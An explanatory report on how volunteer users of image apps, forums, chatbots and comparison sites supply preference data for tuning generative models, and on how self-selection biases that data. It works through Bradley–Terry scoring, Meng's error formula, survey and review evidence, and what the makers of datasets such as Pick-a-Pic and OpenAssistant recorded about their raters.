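# Self-selected users as a source of preference data for generative models

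## How users' choices become training data

In the longest stage of training, an image or text generator learns to imitate a very large collection of existing pictures or writing. The developer then adjusts the model toward outputs that people like, which requires records of what particular people chose. Some of those people are paid to choose, but many others are users who decided to take part by ranking pictures in an image app, voting on a website, or pressing a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. These users are not a random sample of the public, so their tastes may differ from the public's, and a model adjusted to please them may end up with a style that suits them better than other people.

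### One click, from the app to the generator

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built an image app and published its users' choices, as they describe in *Pick-a-Pic*. A user types a prompt (a written request), such as "a fox reading a newspaper", and the app shows two pictures. When the user clicks the one they prefer, the app replaces the other with a new picture, and the user chooses again or declares a tie. This continues until the user changes the prompt or gets bored.

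Each click adds a row to a dataset, recording the prompt, the two images, and which one the person chose. Rows like this are preference data, meaning records of which of several outputs a person liked better, or of whether they liked a single one. In this report, a rater is anyone whose choice enters the data, paid or not, and all the raters behind a dataset make up its rater pool. The row doesn't record why the person chose that image. They may have found it prettier or closer to what they had in mind, or the other image may have had a visible error, such as a fox with three ears.

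Kirstain and colleagues then used over half a million such rows to train a second program, PickScore. It takes a prompt and an image and returns one number, which is higher for images the raters would probably have picked. A program that predicts how much people will like an output is called a reward model. The team started from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a picture matches a caption, and the extra training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

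*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes two ways a developer can use a reward model. The first is to generate several images for each request, without further training the generator, and show the user only the one with the highest score. When Kirstain and colleagues tried this, with some variation in the wording of the prompts, human judges preferred the selected image to the plain generator's output 71.4% of the time. The second is preference tuning, which trains the generator further so that it produces higher-scoring images.

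In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, to score higher on PickScore. The generator makes a group of images for each prompt, PickScore scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) tuned the same generator with a different algorithm, using prompts from Pick-a-Pic's users. Their runs lasted up to 1,000 rounds of 432 image pairs, so PickScore, having been trained on users' earlier choices, could compare about 432,000 pairs without any new ones. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists PickScore as one of three benchmarks for methods of this kind.

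If the tuned generator's pictures all start to look alike, there are at least three possible causes, which are easily confused. The raters may have had unusual tastes. Their tastes may have been ordinary, but a quick click between two thumbnails measures something narrower than what people want from a picture. Or the clicks may have been a good measure of preference, but the developer optimized the generator too strongly for a high score. Recruiting a broader pool of raters addresses only the first cause.

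### From choices to scores

The step from clicks to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every output a score, r, and ties the chance that output A beats output B to the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the left fox has a score of 2 and the right fox a score of 1. The gap is 1, so a rater picks the left fox with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

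Training uses the same formula to learn scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to it. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater clicked the left fox and 1.31 if the rater clicked the right one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over the dataset. PickScore uses a close variant that treats a tie as a 50–50 target.

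The gap therefore describes the rater pool. If 73 of every 100 raters pick the left fox, training pushes the gap toward 1. If the general public would have split evenly, the correct gap for the public would be 0, but the data would not reveal the error. The formula also gives each output only one score, so a 73–27 split among people with firm and opposite tastes yields the same gap as a 73–27 split among people who all waver. Lambert (2026) acknowledges in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such modelling at best reduces many dimensions of value to a single number.

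Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard name for training on preference data through a reward model. Lambert divides RLHF for text into three steps: training a language model to follow requests, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to it, and adjusting the language model toward its higher-scoring answers. The last step maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those its raters saw. The developer sets the penalty's weight, β, which is one of the main controls on how strongly the model is optimized for the score. A small β allows the model to move far from its starting point to raise the score.

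Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noticed that the tuned generator already contains a usable score, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the tuned generator and its probability under the original model. They put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the generator directly on the recorded pairs. Each pair raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger when the score ranks the two in the wrong order. The raters' choices matter as much as they do in RLHF.

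### Volunteers and paid raters

Self-selection means that people choose whether to take part, so participants may have different tastes from people who don't take part. Whether this is a problem depends on the target population, the people whose preferences the data is meant to represent, such as all users of a product or all adults.

Users of image apps and their chat communities are one self-selected source of preference data. According to Midjourney's *Complete Tasks*, the company, which sells an image generator by subscription, asks its users to compare pairs of pictures before it releases a new version. For version 8, it told raters to use their own taste and click the more beautiful image. Midjourney's *High-res rating* invited everyone to do the same at full resolution so that the company could tune versions 8.1 and 8.2.

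Votes on forums and comparison sites are another source of preference data. Two forum replies to the same question with different vote counts can serve as a preference pair, although the earlier reply has had longer to collect votes. Comparison sites are public websites built to collect preferences. On Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or for a tie.

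Chatbots also have feedback buttons, mostly a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. These votes, like all the choices described so far, are explicit feedback, meaning that the user judges deliberately. Companies also log implicit feedback, which is behaviour they interpret as a judgment, such as copying an answer or sharing it with a friend.

Professional raters, not volunteers, probably supply most of the preference data for the best-known chatbots. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models, and puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, which partly explains the appeal of free clicks from users. Some image developers also hire annotators. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images for each prompt, and the developers used those picks to train the model with DPO.

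Paid raters also opted in, but only to a job. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the chatbot forerunner InstructGPT, gives an unusually frank account of how its raters were selected. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task, gave them written instructions, and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Even so, two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. This kind of hiring favours people who want such work and who think like the employer, and their choices reflect both their own tastes and the instructions. Lambert lists how much each contributes as an open question.

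Volunteers also know what they wanted when they typed the prompt, which hired raters do not. Kirstain and colleagues make this their main argument for using real users. They asked friends and colleagues to guess which image a user had chosen. Under a scoring rule that gives half credit for some ties, the guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for PickScore. This is decent evidence that outsiders judge other people's requests poorly, but not much evidence about the wider public, because the correct answers came from the same self-selected users whose clicks had trained PickScore.

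The two groups become harder to distinguish once a company rewards its volunteers. Midjourney gave users free computing time for ranking images, but stopped because of extensive automation and abuse. According to its announcement, *Halting free-gpu rewards*, perhaps as much as 50% of the activity came from people gaming the system for free hours. The company then relied on what it called "altruism and fun". In another announcement, it restored the rewards for the 2,000 most active raters each day.

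Outsiders can seldom check which kind of pool supplied a given model's preference data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where the first step is to define the target population. It cites an analysis that found developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

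### The four points of selection

Selection happens at four points between the public and the finished dataset: who uses the product, what they ask for, who gives feedback and on which outputs, and how much each person contributes.

A product can collect preferences only from its users, so people who never open an image app never rate its images. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted users to its service from a waitlist, and the first names on that list came from its own employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this biased the customer base toward the company's own networks. Midjourney's reward for rating images is useful only to people with an active subscription.

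Users' requests determine which comparisons the data contains. If users mostly request fantasy portraits, the data will include many preferences about fantasy portraits and few about diagrams. Hiring raters does not change this if the prompts still come from users. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), an annotation team scored the images, but the prompts came from real user queries, rebalanced across categories. Meta does something similar for the artificial characters that people chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) drew conversations from user traffic for trained annotators to judge, and capped each character's share at 3%, however popular it was.

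Chatbot feedback buttons look weakest in who gives feedback and which outputs they rate. Few users press them, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that those who do were either delighted or, far more often, disappointed. Whether an answer gets a rating then depends on its quality, which is what the developer wants to estimate. Implicit feedback has a similar problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, so not copying a reply doesn't show that they disliked it. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, and used the annotators' rankings as their main reward instead.

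Pairwise voting has similar but subtler filters. Midjourney's raters can skip a pair when neither image appeals to them, and LongCat's developers discarded every image with a middling score, so the data contain little record of indifference. In the fox example, the winner stays on screen, so the rater's earlier choices determine one of the two images in every later comparison until the prompt changes.

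The usual training objective counts choices without regard to how many people made them, so someone who clicks 1,000 times has 1,000 times the influence of someone who clicks once. Rewarding the day's most active raters encourages this concentration, while a cap on clicks per person, which Pick-a-Pic had, limits it. Kirstain and colleagues also gave less weight to rows from prompts that occurred often. This reduces the influence of a user who made many choices on one prompt, but not of one who wrote hundreds of different prompts. In an extreme case, McAllister and colleagues tuned a generator without a reward model, using a preference dataset that came entirely from one author, who chose between 3,200 pairs of images in about four hours.

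## What self-selection does to an estimate of taste

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its image app's users prefer glossy pictures to plain ones. It has votes only from the users who reacted, so it uses the share among them as its estimate. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error in such an estimate. The paper is mainly about election polls and government records, but the formula holds for any average over people who selected themselves.

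### Three factors in the error

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the participants' average minus the target population's average, and f is the share of that population who take part. The standard deviation of opinion, σ, is 0.5 for a two-way choice if people split evenly and 0 if they all agree. The correlation between taking part and holding the opinion, across the whole population, is ρ. If users who like gloss react more often than other users, ρ is positive and the votes overstate the taste for gloss.

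Participation equals 1 for users who take part and 0 for those who stay out. The participants' average opinion is then the population average of participation times opinion, divided by f, the share of users who take part. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance of participation and opinion, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two times their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) for participation and σ for opinion. The difference between the participants' average and the population's is therefore the correlation times σ√((1 − f)/f).

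This analysis makes no assumption about why people take part, but it does assume that each vote records the voter's real opinion. The formula therefore accounts for who gave the feedback but not for any difference between their clicks and their opinions.

If 0.1% of users react, a realistic rate for chatbot feedback buttons, and ρ is 0.005 and σ is 0.5, the square root is about 31.6. The error is then 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. If users are evenly split, about 58% of the votes will favour gloss.

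A correlation of 0.005 is small mostly because so few people react. In an app with a million users, it means that 579 of the 500,000 glossy fans and 421 of the 500,000 others reacted, so the fans were about 1.4 times as likely to react. Even if all 1,000 reactions came from glossy fans, ρ would only reach about 0.03, a ceiling that follows from Meng's bounds.

Collecting more votes at the same rate doesn't help. With 100 million users the app would get 100,000 votes instead of 1,000, and 58% of them would still favour gloss. To express the damage, Meng asks how large a random sample would have the same typical error. That effective sample size is roughly

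n_eff = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

which is 40 in this example. The number of votes doesn't appear in the formula. It does appear in the usual margin of error, which shrinks from about 3 points at 1,000 votes to 0.3 points at 100,000, while the real error stays at 8. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Raising the *share* of people who take part does help, but less than one might hope. In one of Meng's examples, half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, answer a poll, and ρ is 0.05. The poll is then at most as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters.

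The error carries over to the scores in a reward model. If fans of one output are k times as likely to vote as fans of the other, the odds in the data are k times the true odds, and the Bradley–Terry gap is off by the natural logarithm of k. With the app's numbers, the gap is 0.32 when it should be 0. An error of that size can reverse a result. If only 46% of users prefer the glossy picture, it will still get about 54% of the votes, and a generator tuned on those votes will move toward the picture most users like less.

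### When self-selection does no harm

The error is zero if any one of the three factors is zero. The square root is zero only when the whole target population takes part, which is rare unless the company only wants to please the people who vote. The other two factors are zero more often.

Self-selection doesn't bias the estimate when everyone has the same preference. If everyone would reject the fox with three ears, σ is 0 and it makes no difference who votes. Volunteers should therefore be a good source of data on plain defects and a worse one on style, where people differ.

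Self-selected voters can also give an accurate estimate if taking part is unrelated to the taste in question. They may be younger, richer and keener on technology than the public and still show how much the public likes gloss, provided those traits are unrelated to liking or disliking it. Meng says that data quality is always relative to a purpose. The same votes can have a ρ near 0 for "which picture is sharper?" and a large one for "which picture would you hang on your wall?"

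### What the company can recover

Statisticians call opinions *missing at random* when, among people who are alike on everything the company has recorded, those who gave an opinion hold the same views, on average, as those who didn't. Despite the name, participation can still be very uneven.

For example, suppose a chatbot shows its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on computers but hides them in a menu on phones. Half the users are on computers and half are on phones. Long answers please 80% of computer users and 40% of phone users, or 60% overall. If nine in ten ratings come from computers, raw approval of long answers is 76%. The company knows which device each person used, and on each device the raters resemble the non-raters, so it can recover the 60% figure by giving each device half the weight.

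Opinions are *missing not at random* when the opinion itself affects whether it gets recorded, even among people who look alike in the company's records. For example, suppose 80% of a chatbot's million replies satisfy the user. If satisfied users press thumbs-up once in 4,000 replies and annoyed users press thumbs-down once in 250, the company receives 200 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 20%. A much worse chatbot, with only 20% of its million replies satisfying the user, would get the same counts if all users reacted once in 1,000 replies. No analysis of the ratings alone can distinguish the two chatbots, and weighting by device won't help if the same thing happens on both devices.

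### A test against official records

Vaccination surveys demonstrate this unusually well because their estimates could be checked against official records. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the government's count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

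| Survey | Where respondents came from | Responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Active Facebook users | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known email address or phone number | About 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post | About 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The two large surveys had very small margins of error around inaccurate estimates. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10 for measuring the vaccination rate in April 2021. The official count also had errors, but even allowing for a 5% error in it, Delphi–Facebook's estimates were 14 to 20 percentage points too high.

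The Facebook survey is quite similar to a feedback button. Facebook invited a random sample of its users each day, so the selection came from who uses Facebook and who chose to answer.

Part of the error came from traits that a survey can record. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points lower in the Delphi–Facebook sample than in the adult population, and all three surveys found lower vaccination rates in this group. Delphi–Facebook weighted its responses by age and gender but not by education or race. Household Pulse weighted by education and race too, and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Either its missing answers were not missing at random given the traits it weighted by, because respondents differed from non-respondents in some other way, or some respondents misreported. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship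 as one possible difference. Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment and lent tablets to panellists who had no internet at home.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys in India, an international version of the Facebook survey and a smaller designed survey. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses, compared with 2,700 for the designed survey, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was less accurate.

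*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), written by the Facebook survey's designers, objects to a preprint of the American analysis. The designers accept that their survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that an effective sample size describes only one use of the data, estimating a national average, whereas they had built the survey to track changes and compare places. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the survey ranked the states well. By early May, its rank correlation with the official figures was about 0.8, and by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well. The published version of Bradley and colleagues reports much the same improvement, from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, so the two sides disagree more about the survey's purpose than about the facts.

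This objection matters for preference data because a reward model also has to rank things. The states' ranking survived because the survey overestimated vaccination by roughly similar amounts in most of them. A ranking could also survive when volunteers compare two versions of a generator that differ only in how often they draw extra ears. It is much less likely to survive when the versions differ in style. If the volunteers like gloss more than most people do, the skew favors only the glossier version, which can make the ranking wrong.

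Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that ρ is hard to interpret when people misreport. People who wrongly say they were vaccinated add to the survey's error, as a skewed sample does, and ρ includes both errors. A ρ measured on clicks would likewise combine the effect of who voted with the effect of what a quick vote measures.

### How extreme opinions come to dominate

Online reviews resemble the thumbs-up more closely than vaccination surveys do, since people write them unprompted and about things they chose. People mostly buy what they expect to like, which makes reviews more favorable than the public's opinion would be. Buyers with strong feelings are also more likely to write reviews.

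The second effect can be large even when strong feelings are uncommon. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 diners, 200 loved the restaurant, 100 hated it and 700 thought it was fine. If 10% of those with strong feelings write a review and 1% of the rest do, the restaurant gets 20 raves, 10 complaints and 7 reviews in between. Diners with strong feelings make up 30% of the group but write 81% of the reviews.

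In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On more than two-thirds of the platforms, over 40% of reviews were at the extremes of the scale (one or five stars on a five-star scale). The exceptions included RateBeer and MovieLens. The number of reviews the typical reviewer had written explained 39% of the variation between platforms, and platforms whose users reviewed a lot had fewer extreme ratings. This is probably because people who review every film they see also review the ones they don't feel strongly about.

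Platforms differ in many other ways, so Schoenmueller and colleagues also compared people who had reviewed the same restaurants on Yelp. One- and five-star ratings made up 57% of ratings from infrequent reviewers and 36% of those from frequent reviewers. To test the cause more directly, they ran an experiment in which some participants reviewed the last product they had used and others picked which product to review. Those who reviewed the last product gave fewer extreme ratings. These results are good evidence that choosing when to review pushes ratings toward the extremes, at least for ordinary products.

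Someone who rates thousands of images may give a fairer account of their own experience than someone who rates only once, when angry, which complicates the concern about heavy users.

Extreme ratings don't necessarily distort an average, because raves and complaints can cancel out. Pairwise scores are more sensitive to the missing votes of indifferent people. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 strongly prefer the left picture, 50 strongly prefer the right one, and the other 850 don't care. If only those who care vote, the left picture wins 67% to 33%, and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.69. If everyone had to choose and the indifferent split evenly, it would win 52.5% to 47.5%, with a gap of 0.10. The left picture wins either way, but a reward model trained on the self-selected votes learns a preference about seven times as strong as the public's. A developer could defend using those votes, since people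 who don't care lose nothing when others get their way, but should know that the resulting score measures the taste of people with strong views.

The first kind of selection, in who buys, can skew reviews even if every reviewer is truthful. Li and Hitt (2008), in *Self selection*, argue that early buyers may value different features from later ones. Early buyers of a gadget may care little about ease of use, while later buyers care a lot, and later buyers can't correct for the difference using a star rating. Early users of image generators could plausibly skew preference data in the same way. Schoenmueller and colleagues doubt that this is always a bias, because people considering a product may want to hear from the sort of person who buys it. This argument is weaker if a company later sells the product to everyone.

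### The number that theory cannot supply

The worked example takes its ρ of 0.005 from Meng, who compared a large online survey with the 2016 American election results and found a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were less likely to appear in the survey. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as informative as 400 random ones. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the comparison for 2024 and found a ρ of −0.0030. Although the organisers had matched this survey's respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, state samples of between 85 and 4,222 people were only as informative as 12 to 22 random respondents each.

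When Chooi used the average ρ from 2016 to correct the 2024 polling estimates of Trump's state vote shares, the typical error fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because ρ had changed little between the two elections, and Chooi warns that it may not remain stable.

An image app has no such history to draw on, because there is no election day for taste. Nor can it work out ρ from its own votes. Everyone in the dataset took part, so the data contain no variation in participation to correlate with anything. And because ρ belongs to a particular question, a value for gloss would say little about the length of chatbot answers. Borrowing the election figure is a guess, and the guess matters a great deal. With 0.1% of users reacting and a true split of 50–50, modest differences in ρ separate a useful dataset from a nearly worthless one:

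| How likely glossy fans are to vote, relative to others | ρ | Votes for gloss | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 times | 0.001 | 51.6% | 1,000 |
| 1.4 times | 0.005 | 57.9% | 40 |
| 1.9 times | 0.010 | 65.8% | 10 |

All three rows look plausible for a real app. To find out which one applies, the developer would have to show the same pairs of pictures to a random sample of the target population and get nearly everyone in it to answer.

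## Records of who took part

A developer can check what a dataset's makers recorded about their raters. The makers usually recorded how they recruited people, how many took part and which choices came from the same person. They recorded ages, sexes and countries much less often. These limited records still help to test some common claims, including that volunteers make better raters than paid ones.

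### Image apps

Kirstain and colleagues recruited Pick-a-Pic's users through Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and Discord, and required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had ranked images 968,965 times, an average of about 152 times each. The team banned anyone who generated obscene images, ran several copies of the app at once or clicked implausibly fast. It also limited each person to 1,000 interactions, but periodically raised the limit.

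Almost nothing else about these people is public. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues' *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* (2023) lists the contents of every row, and the only field about the rater is an anonymous number, which shows which raters made the most choices. *PAL* (2024), a paper on modelling people's differing tastes, found 468 users with choices in both the training and the test data. Half of them had given 50 labels or fewer, while the average across the training data was about 133, so a minority of heavy users probably supplied much of the dataset.

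Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, used the history of a public Discord channel instead of recruiting participants. People in the channel typed prompts to a bot, which replied with images, usually four. A user who liked one could send it back to the bot for refinement, and the researchers counted this as choosing it over the others. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 people. Nobody made more than 267 choices, about 1% of the total. The data leave out cases where users liked none of the images and gave up.

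According to the paper's datasheet, the data do not identify groups by age or gender. Wu and colleagues concede that the choices reflect the taste of a small part of humanity, perhaps skewed toward people active in that channel. They add that many of the prompts came from experienced users who had learned which phrasing gets the best results from the generator. One sample prompt asks for a woman and a ragdoll cat on a bench as "cyberpunk art by monet, trending on cgsociety", wording that most people would not use.

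*HPSv3* (2025), a later reward model in the same line, still took its preference labels for Midjourney images directly from Discord. The rest of its labels came from annotators who first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The model therefore learned from some people who qualified by using Midjourney and others who qualified by judging pictures as artists do.

### Did volunteers produce better data?

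Kirstain and colleagues give two reasons for preferring volunteers to crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. First, volunteers write prompts for pictures they actually want. Pick-a-Pic's prompts include "A panda bear as a mad scientist", while a standard set of test captions describes amateur photographs of things like men standing in a kitchen. Second, volunteers know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt.

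PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, while the researchers' friends and colleagues, acting as outside judges, scored 68.0%. The researchers treat this as their main evidence that it is important to use real users' choices as the correct answers. On the same test, a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on Discord choices scored 66.7%, and ImageReward, which learned from paid raters following written criteria, scored 61.1%. When the researchers ranked 45 generator configurations by users' votes, PickScore's ranking correlated with the users' at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for Wu and colleagues' model and 0.49 for ImageReward.

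The argument about prompts is convincing. People who want a picture will ask for different things from people who need to fill in a form, and a generator should be able to handle what its users ask for. But this only supports using volunteers' prompts. A developer could collect those and still hire other people to judge the images.

The comparison with outsiders doesn't support the argument about intent, because PickScore was given only what the friends and colleagues were given, a prompt and two images. Missing information about the users' intentions may well explain why both scored so far below 100%, but it can't explain why one did better than the other.

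The 2.5-point gap between PickScore and the outsiders might be due to chance, since sampling error on a 500-example test could easily move either score by two points. If the gap is real, PickScore probably benefited from training on choices by many of the same users. Each test example came from a different user, and the *PAL* researchers found 468 users in both the training and test sets, which suggests that most of the test users had also helped to train the model. PickScore had no information about who was choosing, but it had learned what this group usually likes, whereas the outsiders had only their own taste to go on. If their taste differed from the group's, their lower score would be a sign of a skewed rater pool, which is nearly the opposite of what Kirstain and colleagues take it to show.

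Another, more mundane explanation is that a model trained on many people's choices averages out their quirks, so it can predict a typical choice better than any one person can. This happens with paid raters too. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a model trained on hired raters' choices agreed with those raters 83.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for a single human. None of the raters had written the prompts, so no private intention was involved. The Discord data had earlier shown a similar pattern. Outsiders identified the image the user had chosen 42.0% of the time and the model did so 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.1% for guessing. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the diversity of people's preferences and didn't mention intent.

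A better test of the intent argument would be to tell the outsiders what each user was hoping for and measure how much their guesses improved. A better test of the data would be to train one copy of a model on volunteers' choices and another on the same number of paid raters' choices between the same images, then test both on people from neither group. The comparison between PickScore and ImageReward was much less controlled. As Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge, ImageReward had less than a fifth as much data, and the models also differed in size and design. The test also consisted of Pick-a-Pic users' choices, which favored PickScore because it was trained on choices from the same source.

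*Human Preference Score v2* used a paid pool of only 57 people, so each had far more influence than a typical Pick-a-Pic user. But the paper reports their sex, age and education, which are unknown for Pick-a-Pic's 6,394 volunteers.

### Edits as votes

PickScore does worse on data from outside Pick-a-Pic, such as data from Picsart. Picsart is an image-editing platform where users can build on someone else's picture, which the company calls remixing. In *Social Reward*, Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024) treated remixes as implicit feedback on AI-generated images. They labelled an image popular if it was in the top 1% by number of remixes over ten months, or if one of the platform's top influencers had remixed it. They paired each popular image with an unpopular one made from the same prompt. This gave them 3 million pairs based on the behaviour of 1.5 million users, over 200 times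 as many users as Pick-a-Pic had.

Isajanyan and colleagues guarded against some obvious distortions. They matched the images in each pair for how long they had been on display, and they showed all the images under a single Picsart profile so that none could benefit from its creator's following. The influencer rule, however, deliberately gives some people's edits more weight than others', on the theory that top creators are better judges of what will catch on.

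They trained a reward model called Social Reward on these pairs and compared it with existing ones:

| Reward model | Source of its preference data | Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic choices | Accuracy on Picsart remixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic volunteers | 70.5% | 62.6% |
| Social Reward | Picsart remixes | Not tested | 69.7% |
| Human Preference Score | Discord users | 66.7% | Not tested |
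| ImageReward | Paid raters | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Human Preference Score v2 | Paid raters | Not tested | 59.4% |
| Random guessing | None | 56.8% | 50% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so only figures in the same column are comparable. In each column, the model trained on that pool's own behaviour comes first. Isajanyan and colleagues attribute PickScore's second place on Picsart to its training data from real users, since the models ranked below it learned from paid raters. This is possible, but PickScore leads ImageReward by only about two points, and the models differ in other ways too.

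The table can't show how much of the difference between Picsart and Pick-a-Pic comes from their users' tastes, because the recorded actions and the prompts also differed. Pick-a-Pic recorded clicks and Picsart recorded remixes, and people may remix a dull image because it is useful raw material. Picsart's popular images include a blue and purple gradient and a round golden frame on a black background. The same person could reasonably click on a dragon in Pick-a-Pic and remix a gradient in Picsart. A measure of how well an image matches its prompt predicted remixes only 51.9% of the time, and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a general score for attractiveness, did so 55.3% of the time. Picsart's users also requested backgrounds, flowers, interiors and fashion more often.

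### Forum votes and volunteer projects

Reddit readers vote replies up or down in topic forums called subreddits. Stanford researchers turned votes from 18 subreddits into 385,563 preference pairs and released them as the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*. Because earlier replies have more time to collect votes, the researchers inferred a preference only when the later reply had the higher score.

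The dataset card warns that users of these subreddits don't represent the broader population, and cites Pew Research for the fact that Reddit users overall are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. It has no figures for individual subreddits. Even good figures on Reddit's users would not describe its voters, who are a self-selected subset of them. The data contain only each reply's total score, so nobody can work out how many people voted or whether the same few voted on everything.

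The pairs are easier to count by subject than by person. Three subreddits, where people put questions to engineers, cooks and bakers, supply 42% of the pairs, while those for historians and social scientists together supply less than 2%. The researchers took at most 50 replies from each post to stop busy threads from dominating, but 50 replies can still make up to 1,225 pairs.

Whoever the voters are, earlier Reddit votes also influence later ones, because readers can see a reply's current score and a high score attracts more upvotes. The Stanford team acknowledges that the results might have been different if people had voted independently, without seeing the scores. A reply's lead may therefore partly reflect the order in which people voted.

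OpenAssistant, a project to build open training data for chatbots, asked its contributors about themselves, which is unusual among volunteer projects. Over 13,500 volunteers wrote messages for both sides of a conversation and ranked each other's replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes a survey that the organisers announced on the project's Discord channel. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education varied widely, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project.

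The respondents to this survey were also self-selected. They made up about 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues say that the sample favours people who were active on Discord at the time. More than 95% of respondents said they were glad to have contributed, which is unsurprising because they were still following the project's announcements. The paper later gives 89.1% as the share of men among annotators in general, but the survey supports that figure only for its respondents. Still, most of the volunteers were probably men. If only half were, men would have to have been about eight times as likely as everyone else to answer.

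Kilcher and colleagues have no breakdown of contributors by country, but the languages they used give some idea of how they found the project. English and Spanish dominate the 35 languages in the dataset. English was predictable, since the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. The researchers attribute the Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the project widely. A few people with large audiences can apparently change the make-up of a rater pool.

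A small number of "power users" contributed much of the OpenAssistant data, and the project encouraged them with points and leaderboards. Kilcher and colleagues think the data probably overrepresents these users' values and interests. At least three volunteers ranked each set of replies and a voting method merged their rankings, which partly protected the rankings from this bias, but there was no similar protection for what people chose to write.

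OpenAssistant's guidelines required volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's rules, with accuracy and helpfulness first, and to set aside their personal beliefs. Volunteers also had to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings. To the extent that they complied, the rankings measure rule-following rather than the taste of young men, and there is no obvious reason why men of 26 should judge rule-following differently from anyone else. The skew toward young men probably matters more for the subjects of the conversations. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that starting some conversations from random Wikipedia pages might help broaden the subjects.

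### Comparison sites

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the early voters on the site now called Arena. Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 users cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%.

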